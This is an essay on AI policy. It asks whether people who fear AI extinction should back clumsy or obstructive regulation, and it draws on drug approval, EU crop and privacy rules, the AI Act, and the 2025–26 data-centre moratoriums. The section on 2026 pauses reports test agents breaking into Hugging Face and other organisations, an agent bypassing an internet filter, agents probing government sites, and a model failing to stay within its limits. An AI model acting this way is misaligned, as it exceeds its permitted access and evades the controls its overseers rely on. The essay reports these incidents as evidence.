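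Dickinson and Frazier would prefer to let courts apply the existing law of negligence, defective products and defamation as harms appear. They admit that courts are slow but say that slowness "can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes". People who fear AI apply the same reasoning to the technology itself. Dickinson and Frazier most fear a bad statute that nobody repeals, while Lowenstein most fears a misaligned system that nobody can switch off. If the system really could kill everyone, the second fear is more serious, because a legislature can eventually repeal even a very bad law, but no court can compensate the victims of extinction.

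Delay can also be a means of getting governance. In April 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published both sides of this argument. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* called blocking data centres a "tempting shortcut" and said the real task was democratic oversight. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* answered that a moratorium was the only leverage ordinary people had to force that oversight. Companies will bargain to end a moratorium if its sponsors can say what would end it, but they cannot negotiate an end to a law that is deliberately vague.

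### Condemning the FDA and wanting another one

Many of the people most afraid of AI are libertarians or close to it, and they have spent years documenting how drug regulators, licensing boards and zoning rules hold back useful things. The complaint is spreading beyond them. Frazier opens *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* with a quotation that blames regulation and "institutional sclerosis" for scarcity and slow progress, then says readers might understandably attribute it to the Republican Party or the free-market economist Milton Friedman.

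The LessWrong post that answered the charge of inconsistency, written by one of these libertarians, reasons much as Lowenstein did about the lethal pill. Libertarians who think regulation violates people's sovereignty can object to regulating AI too. Those who dislike regulation only because it slows technology have no such objection if they expect AI to kill everyone. The post argues that government fails in familiar ways, the most familiar being delay, rather than acting like a "malicious genie" that does the opposite of whatever people ask. Telling these libertarians that governments ruin whatever they touch therefore doesn't weaken their case, since they are counting on that failure to slow AI.

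Dean Ball, on the other side of the debate, confirms that the disagreement is about danger. He worked for five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan, and 80,000 Hours describes him as very sceptical of most proposals for governing AI. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he writes that he too would support banning AI development if he believed that an AI could go overnight from today's science to fully working molecular machines, as Yudkowsky has suggested. He doesn't believe this because, he argues, people learn most things about the world by experiment, and no amount of intelligence makes experiments unnecessary. For example, if a dry planet were about to get rain, nobody could calculate exactly where rivers and lakes would form in less time than they would take to form. He thinks a misaligned AI would fail to take over the world, since that would also require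 money, closely held knowledge and a way past many systems under human supervision.

So the plain inconsistency disappears if AI is far more dangerous than drugs or houses. This is the only reply that easily defends both people who design dysfunctional rules and people who tolerate them. But it does not excuse a rule that also stops harmless products, and failing to get a narrower rule is an excuse only if someone tried to get one.

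Even a libertarian who is frightened of AI may consistently refuse to welcome slow and clumsy regulation. The LessWrong post gives an example from one of its early readers. Without regulation, AGI arrives in 10 years, with a 90 per cent chance of disaster and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia under some company's chief executive. With regulation, it arrives in 20 years, and the chance that someone aligns it doubles to 20 per cent. But if there is a 75 per cent chance that the government then uses the aligned AGI to impose a dictatorship, the chance of a good future falls from 10 per cent to 5. Regulation would improve the odds in this example only if the chance of dictatorship were below 50 per cent. Whether a person should welcome the regulation depends on that chance, and nobody has much evidence about it.

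A reader of the post observed that libertarians dislike regulation so much that only the most pessimistic of them will ask for it. Their support therefore shows how frightened they are, but it is little evidence of whether the regulation would work.

A deeper inconsistency is that Lowenstein thinks the campaigners who used lawsuits and procedure to hold up nuclear power did great harm, yet they too sincerely believed they were opposing a technology that could kill enormous numbers of people. If sincere belief in an extreme danger entitles people to make government work badly, it entitled those campaigners, and it entitles people who are convinced that vaccines are poisonous to obstruct vaccine approval. Lowenstein can answer that he is right about AI and the campaigners were wrong about reactors. He may be right, but everyone who uses this method believes the same of themselves, and rules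 requiring competence and stated reasons exist partly to catch the people who are mistaken.

### An extreme threat and a second-best rule

People who fear extinction find one reply most persuasive, that good governance is dispensable when the stakes are high enough. Economists have formalized part of this idea. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, satisfying all the others may make things worse. If Congress will not pass a well-made law on frontier AI, a rule that is bad by textbook standards could still be better than none. Governments accept this in emergencies, when they close borders or requisition factories with little consultation.

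That argument supports accepting a clumsy rule if the threat is real and nobody could pass a better rule. It doesn't justify making the rule clumsier. To justify that, the designer needs to show that each added defect would delay AI more than an honest limit would for the same political effort. Lowenstein's bill fails that test because its clauses on jobs barely restrict frontier training and its vagueness favours the companies with the best lawyers.

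### Putting the reason in the preamble

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person taking it could not announce the principle behind it. This test applies naturally to statutes, because many begin by stating why the legislature is acting.

Openly seeking a halt to AI development passes Kant's test, which rules out a policy that works only while the people it relies on do not understand it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The Asterisk essayist, replying to comments on the magazine's site, found it revealing that Sanders's public message led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs, while the bill's findings led with quotations about extinction.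 But both sets of reasons were published, so the difference in emphasis does not make either a pretext. The bill remains unpopular among politicians, but Kant's test does not require a policy to be popular. None of the potential 2028 Democratic presidential candidates whom Axios questioned embraced a halt, although almost none criticised it.

A clumsy rule can also be consistent with good governance if its sponsors accept it because they have no better one. They could write in its preamble that Congress does not yet know how to certify AI as safe, that the rule will sometimes hold back harmless systems, and that it will expire in four years. Klein openly made much the same point in a column on imperfect rules. Legislators could vote for that preamble without embarrassment, and a court reviewing the agency's work could see the real reasons for it.

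A rule designed for dysfunction could not work if its purpose were stated openly. Its preamble would have to say that Congress was giving the agency vague duties so that no company could fulfil them. Senators who wanted their clauses to work would withdraw their support. The agency's slowness was supposed to come from officials who honestly fear approving something harmful, and few such officials would take a job whose stated purpose was to waste applicants' time. Besides, a Congress willing to sign that preamble would be willing to order a halt, and would not need the dysfunction. Deliberate dysfunction is therefore useful only when legislators would refuse an open request for delay.

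People who merely tolerate obstruction do not have to write a preamble justifying it, but their silence may still harm them. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues against associating the safety movement with arguments that are "both wrong and very partisan", such as the claim that data centres are draining the country's water. It cites how the technology industry's right wing reacted against progressive overreach in 2024.

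A supporter of obstruction can reject Kant's test. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that if only results matter, it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Deceiving a few senators to prevent human extinction does not seem monstrous if it would work. But this defence depends on secrecy, and the plan has been on a public website since 2022, so a company lobbyist could hand any senator a copy. The campaigners who would carry it out also want governments to believe their warnings about extinction. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, thinks the pause is already on its way to becoming "the canonical bad idea in AI policy", and a senator who discovers that a campaigner invented a concern about jobs will have a reason to doubt those warnings too.

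## How far dysfunctional regulation has slowed technologies, AI included

Campaigners accept that risk to gain time, which makes sense only if clumsy rules slow the industries they cover. Lowenstein relied mostly on the FDA's reputation to argue that they do, and many opponents of regulation agree with him. *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3*, a From the New World essay against overlapping AI rules, quotes a prediction that copying the environmental review law NEPA "would likely grind AI innovation to a halt".

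Grace offers the FDA's slowing of the drug industry as a counterexample to the view that no rule can hold a technology back for long. She suspects that people overlook it because they are used to the current pace of new drugs. She also asks how funding, input prices and regulation could have no effect on research, and whether people who hold this view also think nobody can speed a technology up. She thinks slowing AI a lot would generally be enough, even without stopping it completely.

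One reader answered that AI faces three obstacles that none of her examples faced all at once: few voters care about extinction, a halt would have large and visible costs, and many countries would have to act together quickly. Another reader thought her examples had already overcome the second and third, and that campaigners could change the first by persuading people.

Governments can clearly hold back some technologies, but it is harder to say how much of the delay comes from clumsy rules. The best evidence concerns drugs, crops, apps and construction.

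### New drugs after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He studied the 1962 law that required proof that drugs work and gave the FDA control over clinical tests. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

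Other things changed in those years too, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that companies introduce new drugs to close the gap between the number they want on the market and the number already there. In his model, the number they want depends on how many prescriptions people bought, and how much people spent on doctors, about two years earlier. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and then put in the later figures. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

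A comparison with Britain also suggested that regulation had slowed the introduction of new drugs in the United States. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman also compared the value of the drugs patients went without with the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases, not counting any gain in safety.

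His model rests on 15 yearly observations and considers only demand. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that it therefore attributes to the law the effects of anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and better toxicology had made testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that this fear would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

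Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes. British companies worked with the same science and had lived through the same scandal, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the American law, the law roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar. Their statistical models similarly estimated that regulation raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in cost. They thought this was probably an underestimate, because British companies also had to satisfy the FDA if they wanted to sell in America.

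So the law did slow the industry, though by much less than Peltzman claimed. How it did so matters to anyone who hopes to copy the effect. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, write that the main cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments a company must run before the agency decides, not from the decision itself. The timing supports them, because new drug introductions had already fallen to 17 a year in 1963–66, while the average approval time was still rising from 7 months in 1962 to the 27 months it reached after 1967. Cautious officials probably caused some of the delay, but much of it seems to have come from a clear requirement for proof that was expensive to meet. That is closer to Klein's interpretability requirement than to the vague duties Lowenstein wanted.

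A slow agency can speed up when a government wants a product badly enough. *Peltzman Revisited* credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. A government that came to see AI as essential to its security could likewise speed up an AI agency, so people who favor obstruction can't count on it to delay AI when the stakes are highest.

### Modified crops in Europe

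The European Union's treatment of genetically modified crops is closer to what Lowenstein had in mind. Companies needed approval to sell a new modified crop or food, and national governments voted on the applications. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2004, though no law announced a halt. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Companies could still apply, but their applications stalled after the early stages.

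The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel examined the general halt and 27 individual applications. In 2006 the panel found that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications. This is unusually good evidence of delay because the panel could look at where each application had stopped.

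The European halt on approvals is weaker evidence that delay held back the technology. Despite the halt, the area of modified crops planted worldwide almost tripled, from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to about 81 million in 2004. It is also unclear how many modified crops Europeans would have bought, since many shoppers disliked them and supermarkets had begun removing them from their own brands. In the two decades after approvals resumed, European farmers grew hardly any modified crop except one type of maize that the EU had authorised in 1998.

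The halt also came from governments that opposed the product and used the procedure to stop it. It shows that enough governments can deliberately block a product for years, but not that an agency would do the same by accident. A halt in a single region would do little to delay AI if companies elsewhere kept going.

### Apps and Europe's privacy law

Most software, unlike drugs and crops, does not need approval before sale. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires app developers to protect people's data and get consent for many uses of it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

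*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches then fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to become popular fell nearly as much, so people would have used some of the missing apps. Using a model of the app market, the paper estimates that GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

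Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated apps from its store around the time the GDPR took effect. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard. In 2018 it began removing outdated apps for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had the same number of apps in the second quarter of 2018 as in the first. Over the following quarters Apple's store lost about a tenth of its apps, only slightly more than it had lost beforehand.

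Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and judged that they came too early or too late to explain the apps' disappearance. The Oxford researchers think Janßen's team missed Google's removal of apps. The question is hard to settle without Google's own records of what it removed, and there is no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison, because the GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU.

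Besides using Google's records, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The answers are self-reported, and the survey missed developers who had left the business. It is reasonable evidence that the law discouraged some developers, but it cannot confirm that the law removed a third of all apps.

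The GDPR probably slowed small developers, though by an unknown amount. It did not slow research at the largest technology companies to a similar degree. Google, Meta and Microsoft have worked under it since 2018, and language models grew rapidly after that.

### Environmental statements and reactors

The longest delays are in construction, where agencies must finish NEPA's environmental impact statements before they approve major federal projects. The 136 statements that agencies finalised in 2020 took an average of 1,763 days, or more than 4.8 years, according to a count by the economist Eli Dourado that Crawford quotes in the Roots of Progress essay on review and approval.

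This figure measures how long the statement took, which may differ from how long it delayed the project. Sponsors often spend the same years raising money, buying land and changing the design, and Dourado's count has no comparison group of similar projects that needed no statement. It also leaves out projects whose sponsors gave up before the statement was finished, so the true delay could be longer or shorter than the average. Most federal decisions avoid this delay because agencies clear them with a short exemption. Agencies write full statements for fewer than one in a hundred. In 2023 Congress set an extendable two-year limit for the statements, which shows that legislators sometimes try to undo a delay they have created.

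Nuclear power is a less certain case. Reactors became slow and expensive to build, and their share of the world's electricity levelled off at about 10 per cent. Crawford mainly blames the rapid tightening of American rules around 1970, but he calls the cause controversial and notes that some other countries applied the same radiation standard more reasonably.

### What the slowed industries have in common

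The evidence of delay is strongest for drugs, crops and federal construction, where a company must wait for official approval before it can proceed. It is weakest for apps, where a developer can carry on and risk a fine. Drug companies, seed companies and builders also deal in physical things at a limited number of places, so officials would notice an unapproved dam or unapproved seed sold to thousands of farmers.

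Even the FDA has much less power over a company once it has approved the company's drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs it approved in 2008, whose makers had promised further research as a condition of approval. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of the 85 promised studies. A law that lets AI companies release models and submit reports afterwards is more like those promises than like the original approval.

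Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether the FDA's system is good.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can identify the product | A molecule with a fixed formula | Companies and users can change a model after approval, and nobody has settled when it becomes a new one |
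| The makers are known | They need patents and register their drugs | A few large companies for now, though cheaper methods could let in smaller ones |
| Tests can detect the harm | Doctors have studied liver damage and other common harms for decades | There is no established measure of catastrophic risk, and a model may behave well only while someone is testing it |
| Outsiders can see the tests | Hospitals and independent scientists take part | Companies test in private and report unevenly |
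| Secret development is difficult | Doctors, insurers and police all make unapproved sales harder | Very large training runs need data centres whose owners could report them |
| An unreleased product does little harm | A failed drug sits on a shelf | Thieves could copy the model and use it |

Some of these obstacles would help someone who only wants delay. If the law forbids releasing a new model without an agency's approval, and the agency cannot define what counts as one or agree on a test, companies will have to wait. Carpenter and Ezell want the agency's decisions to be meaningful, so they count the lack of good tests among the greatest impediments to approval regulation. Lowenstein would welcome the delay even if the agency never reached a decision.

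An official who wanted to block AI development would face other obstacles too. If companies train and test in private, officials may not know there is anything to block. Supervision on the necessary scale would also be expensive. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that no similar oversight exists for AI developers.

### Training inside a company

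Training a frontier model has some of the features that made other industries easy to slow down. It takes place at a few very large sites, costs enormous sums, and is mostly done by a handful of companies. But training doesn't require selling anything, so a company waiting for permission to release one model can already be using it to help build the next. The drug companies Peltzman studied couldn't do this, because a drug they weren't allowed to sell earned nothing and couldn't help them invent the next one.

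One weakness of the EU's AI Act is that most of its duties start when a company puts a model or system on the European market. The Act has exceptions for research before that point, but *Position* (2025), a paper written to help AI researchers work out whether the Act applies to them, warns that they may lose those exceptions by publishing. A university group that releases its model for other scientists to check could therefore take on duties that a company avoids by keeping a stronger model to itself.

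From the New World's essay recommends that governments focus their rules on the stage just before a product reaches users, partly because most of the research is complete by then. For the same reason, someone who wants to slow research should want the rules to apply earlier. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or for operating the data centres that host them. Such a requirement would meet most of the conditions that slowed drugs and federal projects. By October 2026, neither the United States nor the EU had introduced one.

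### What AI rules have done so far

Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of how the AI rules of 2025 and 2026 affected the number of models companies released or the money they invested. The nearest evidence is *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), which searched public records on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for references to the EU's AI Act. It covers repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

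A search of more than 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million notes on changes found only about 1,500 English-language records that actually referred to the Act. The description pages among them mostly stated who was responsible for complying, often the people who downloaded the model, and seldom explained how anyone had complied. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply to them because their model was not a general-purpose one.

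This suggests that the Act has taken up little of most developers' attention, but it doesn't rule out other effects. Developers can comply without mentioning a law, and models that the Act deterred people from publishing have no pages to count. Free open models without "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable systems, also have lighter duties. The largest companies' closed models, which matter most to someone who fears extinction, are mostly not on the platform.

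Europeans have had to wait longer for some finished AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to people in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after people in the United States and Britain. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, after postponing it the previous summer in a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator over training data. Privacy law caused most of this delay, and both companies kept developing new models in the meantime. These cases are evidence that rules can delay a launch in one region, but not that they delayed frontier AI development.

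### Regulators running late

Regulators can also be slow to put rules into effect, which gives companies more time before they must comply. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. The bodies writing the technical standards fell behind, and companies complained that they could not prepare without detailed requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

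The postponed duties mostly concern how people use AI in hiring, schools and hospitals, so they would have done little to slow frontier training even if they had taken effect on time.

The longer postponement, 16 months, is a long time in AI. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and the British government's AI Security Institute later put the doubling time for a similar measure at a little over four months. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow 16-fold during the postponement. This is only an extrapolation, because METR says its current tests are unreliable for tasks above 16 hours, and the best models have already reached that level.

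QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI score on the hardest section of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the section. This rise took 14 months, less time than the EU added to its deadline.

The same speed would make a real approval step very powerful. Suppose OpenAI had needed permission to release GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agency had taken 27 months, as the FDA did on average after 1967. The review would run until November 2027, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-5's successor. A clumsy agency with a veto could delay AI products by that much, but so far no legislature in the United States or Europe has given an agency a veto over frontier models.

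### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 after accidents. The most serious was the break-in at Hugging Face in July by agents that OpenAI was testing. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level of danger in its own safety framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

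Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported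 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

In each case the company's own managers decided to stop within days or weeks of finding a problem, and no agency was delaying an application. Regulation may still have had some influence, since companies that expect investigations have a reason to look careful. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun examining the leading AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. But fear of investigation depends on officials who might act quickly, so it is different from delay by a slow permit office.

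These pauses covered training and in-house use, which rules on products miss. But they were short or uncertain. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month doubling time, and a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Companies can also withdraw promises to pause, as Anthropic had already done in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

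The same incidents could have caused far longer delays if regulators had held a veto. After a patient's death at Johns Hopkins, a federal office stopped the university's research, and the institutions that survived the crackdown were much slower for years afterwards. An AI agency with authority over when training could resume might have turned OpenAI's two weeks into many months. That is the most plausible way for an obstructive agency to delay frontier AI, but the agency would need clear legal power over training, which a bill made of vague clauses about jobs and bias would not provide.

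## The data-centre moratorium fights of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 no American agency could order OpenAI to stop a training run, but state and local officials could refuse permission to build the data centres where companies train their models, and many did. These are warehouses of computers, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Most opponents worried about electricity bills, water and noise, but some of the politicians and campaigners who joined them also feared advanced AI. Their experience is the best available evidence of what people with that fear can gain from obstruction that others started.

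### How the moratoriums spread

In October 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national halt to new data centres. Mitch Jones, who runs its policy work, recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders took it up in December. *Bernie Sanders Calls for a Moratorium on New AI Data Centers* (MindPulse Network, 2025) gives his reasons as inequality, the environment and the concentration of technological power.

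On 23 February 2026 the mayor of Denver announced a citywide moratorium. Sanders responded the same day in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, saying that nobody could now call his proposal fringe. His statement discussed resources and jobs, then ended with the fear that AI could escape human control. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium.

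In April, Maine's legislature approved LD 307, which would have been the first statewide pause, barring permits for large data centres until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project that had strong local support, according to Brookings. Legislators failed to override the veto, and Mills then set up the study commission the bill had called for, according to an interview by Melinda Tuhus. Days after the veto, Mills suspended her campaign for the Senate, leaving the Democratic primary to a candidate who supported the pause.

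Baltimore's city council declared a data-centre moratorium on 11 May. Waging Nonviolence (2026) reported that by June Seattle had become the largest American city with one, after a climate group, local socialists and others spent months holding public discussions about data centres and the AI industry.

In July New York became the first state to impose a pause, when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order stopping state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. Legislators thought the order was too weak. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that by 2 December a law with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul's desk.

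Texas matters more than any of these because it has 25 to 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States, according to *Guardian* figures in Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more in August and environmental permits in September (Lacalle, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*). An automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month after the September pause began and cleared 17 data centres, whose permits the state then suspended pending an investigation (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*).

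Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. Her campaign had called his moratorium a scam and said he would probably lift it right after the vote. About two weeks after the election, his office told the state's environmental regulator to resume issuing permits. One of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre with its own gas-fired power plant. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January 2027, which leaves developers about two months to get their permits.

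Data centres featured in 41 ballot measures in 10 states that November (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Voters approved nearly every proposed halt or restriction, including at least 14 in Ohio municipalities and eight in Maine. When New Mexico legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had pledged to pause large new projects on her first day (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026).

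Democrats also won both chambers of Congress, and on 17 November several House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to demand a vote on the Sanders bill. The bill still has little chance of becoming law soon. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). They would need 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and 67 to override a veto by President Trump, who wants more data centres.

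### What the Sanders bill would stop

The text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) treats all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites under common control, as a single data centre. It counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware directly with liquid.

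Nobody could build or upgrade such a site, so work on half-finished ones would stop. Existing data centres could keep running, and companies could keep training models in them. The bill does not define "upgrading" either. Since its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, a regulator could argue that replacing old chips with better ones is an upgrade. The bill would then restrict frontier AI much more than a ban on new buildings would.

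The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres or large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so American chip makers would lose most of their foreign AI customers at once.

Commentators disagree about what would end the moratorium. Taylor and Levin (2026), in *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech*, wrote that the ban would lift once laws constrained the harms data centres do. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, listed a much longer set of demands in Asterisk. Purser's reading is the right one. The ban would continue until all of these conditions were met:

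1. The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
2. The economic gains from AI benefit workers, through measures that include preventing job losses and sharing the companies' wealth.
3. New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities agree.
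4. One of the laws that achieve this expressly ends the moratorium.

The confusion may come from the bill's phrase "1 or more laws". This lets Congress spread the conditions over several statutes, but it does not let Congress satisfy only one condition.

Only the last condition has legal force. If Congress met the others but did not end the moratorium, the ban would continue. A later majority in Congress could also repeal the ban, with the president's signature, without meeting any of the conditions. In the other three, the sponsors set out what they want before construction resumes. These are far more specific than the promise of "safety and prosperity" in Brookings' summary, although it would be hard to tell when a law had ensured that AI's gains benefit workers.

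The first condition would give the United States something like Lowenstein's FDA for AI, since "safe and effective" is the standard the FDA applies to drugs. But like other product rules, it would not restrict in-house training. The bill would therefore limit frontier training most while the moratorium lasted, by holding down compute. Once its conditions were met, the remaining limit would mostly affect sales.

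Fear of extinction is a small part of the text. The findings open with ten warnings about AI from well-known people. Six are about jobs, and only Geoffrey Hinton's gives a probability of extinction, a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes people out. The second set of findings is more directly about safety, because it quotes calls for a pause and for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### How people who fear AI divide over it

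One LessWrong writer who fears AI does not support a data-centre moratorium as good policy, but would tolerate parts of one if that strengthened an anti-AI bloc and gave safety advocates a stake in it. The writer imagined asking a relative on a county commission to add a clause to a local ban that would forbid AI companies from releasing untested models in the county. In this imagined conversation, the commissioner objects that this sounds like a matter for the state. The writer doesn't mind, because a legal fight would get people thinking about what an untested model is. Similar clauses could go into ballot measures, which put their wording in front of many voters even when they fail.

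This is a mild form of the obstruction position. The writer accepts a flawed and perhaps unlawful rule for its side effects, which are publicity and alliances rather than delay. Unlike Lowenstein's clauses on bias, the added clause also states what its author is worried about, so nobody who voted for it would be misled about its purpose.

Another LessWrong writer, who wants a treaty banning superintelligence, opposed the moratorium soon after Sanders announced he would introduce a bill. This writer thought even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only months, because existing data centres would keep running and companies would spend their money on better research, or on power supplies for when building resumed.

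The writer gave no calculation, but a rough one supports the claim. Suppose that the companies' compute normally doubles each year, and that better algorithms triple what each chip can do, in line with the estimate by Scher and colleagues. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. In a year without new chips it would only triple, leaving the companies with half the effective compute they would otherwise have had. At their normal pace they would make that up in log 2 / log 6 = 0.39 years, or between four and five months. If their compute normally quadrupled each year, the delay would be nearly seven months.

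The true delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, or shorter, if companies moved chips from serving customers to training. Some in the same discussion expected a jump in capabilities when the freeze ended, which would further reduce the time gained.

The writer who opposed the moratorium also feared it would tie AI safety to one party. The writer thought the best outcome was for the bill to get Washington used to the idea of a pause and then fail, but conceded that a delay of six to twelve months might be useful if it pushed important decisions into the next presidency.

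Andy Masley, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, has spent more than a year correcting false claims about data centres' use of water and power. He also takes the risks of advanced AI seriously. He is unsure how the backlash against data centres affects AI safety but suspects the effect is neutral to somewhat harmful, for three main reasons. First, frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knew of no local ban that had affected one. Restrictions elsewhere make AI slower and more expensive for the public while companies keep training stronger models. Second, voters may come to think that a politician who bans data centres is tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate the models, and so see no need for another AI law. Third, campaigners who repeat misleading statistics because they are useful would lose the trust that safety advocates depend on.

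He wrote that nothing short of a national moratorium with strong export controls seemed likely to slow AI much, and the Sanders bill contains both.

Elsewhere on LessWrong, a reader compared local bans with campaigns against natural gas pipelines, which can help or harm the climate depending on what replaces the gas. People who live beside a planned data centre gain if it moves to another county, but people who fear extinction from AI do not, and they are worse off if the new county has weaker laws. The reply was that the neighbours had rallied where they had the most power and were achieving more than the people who worried about extinction.

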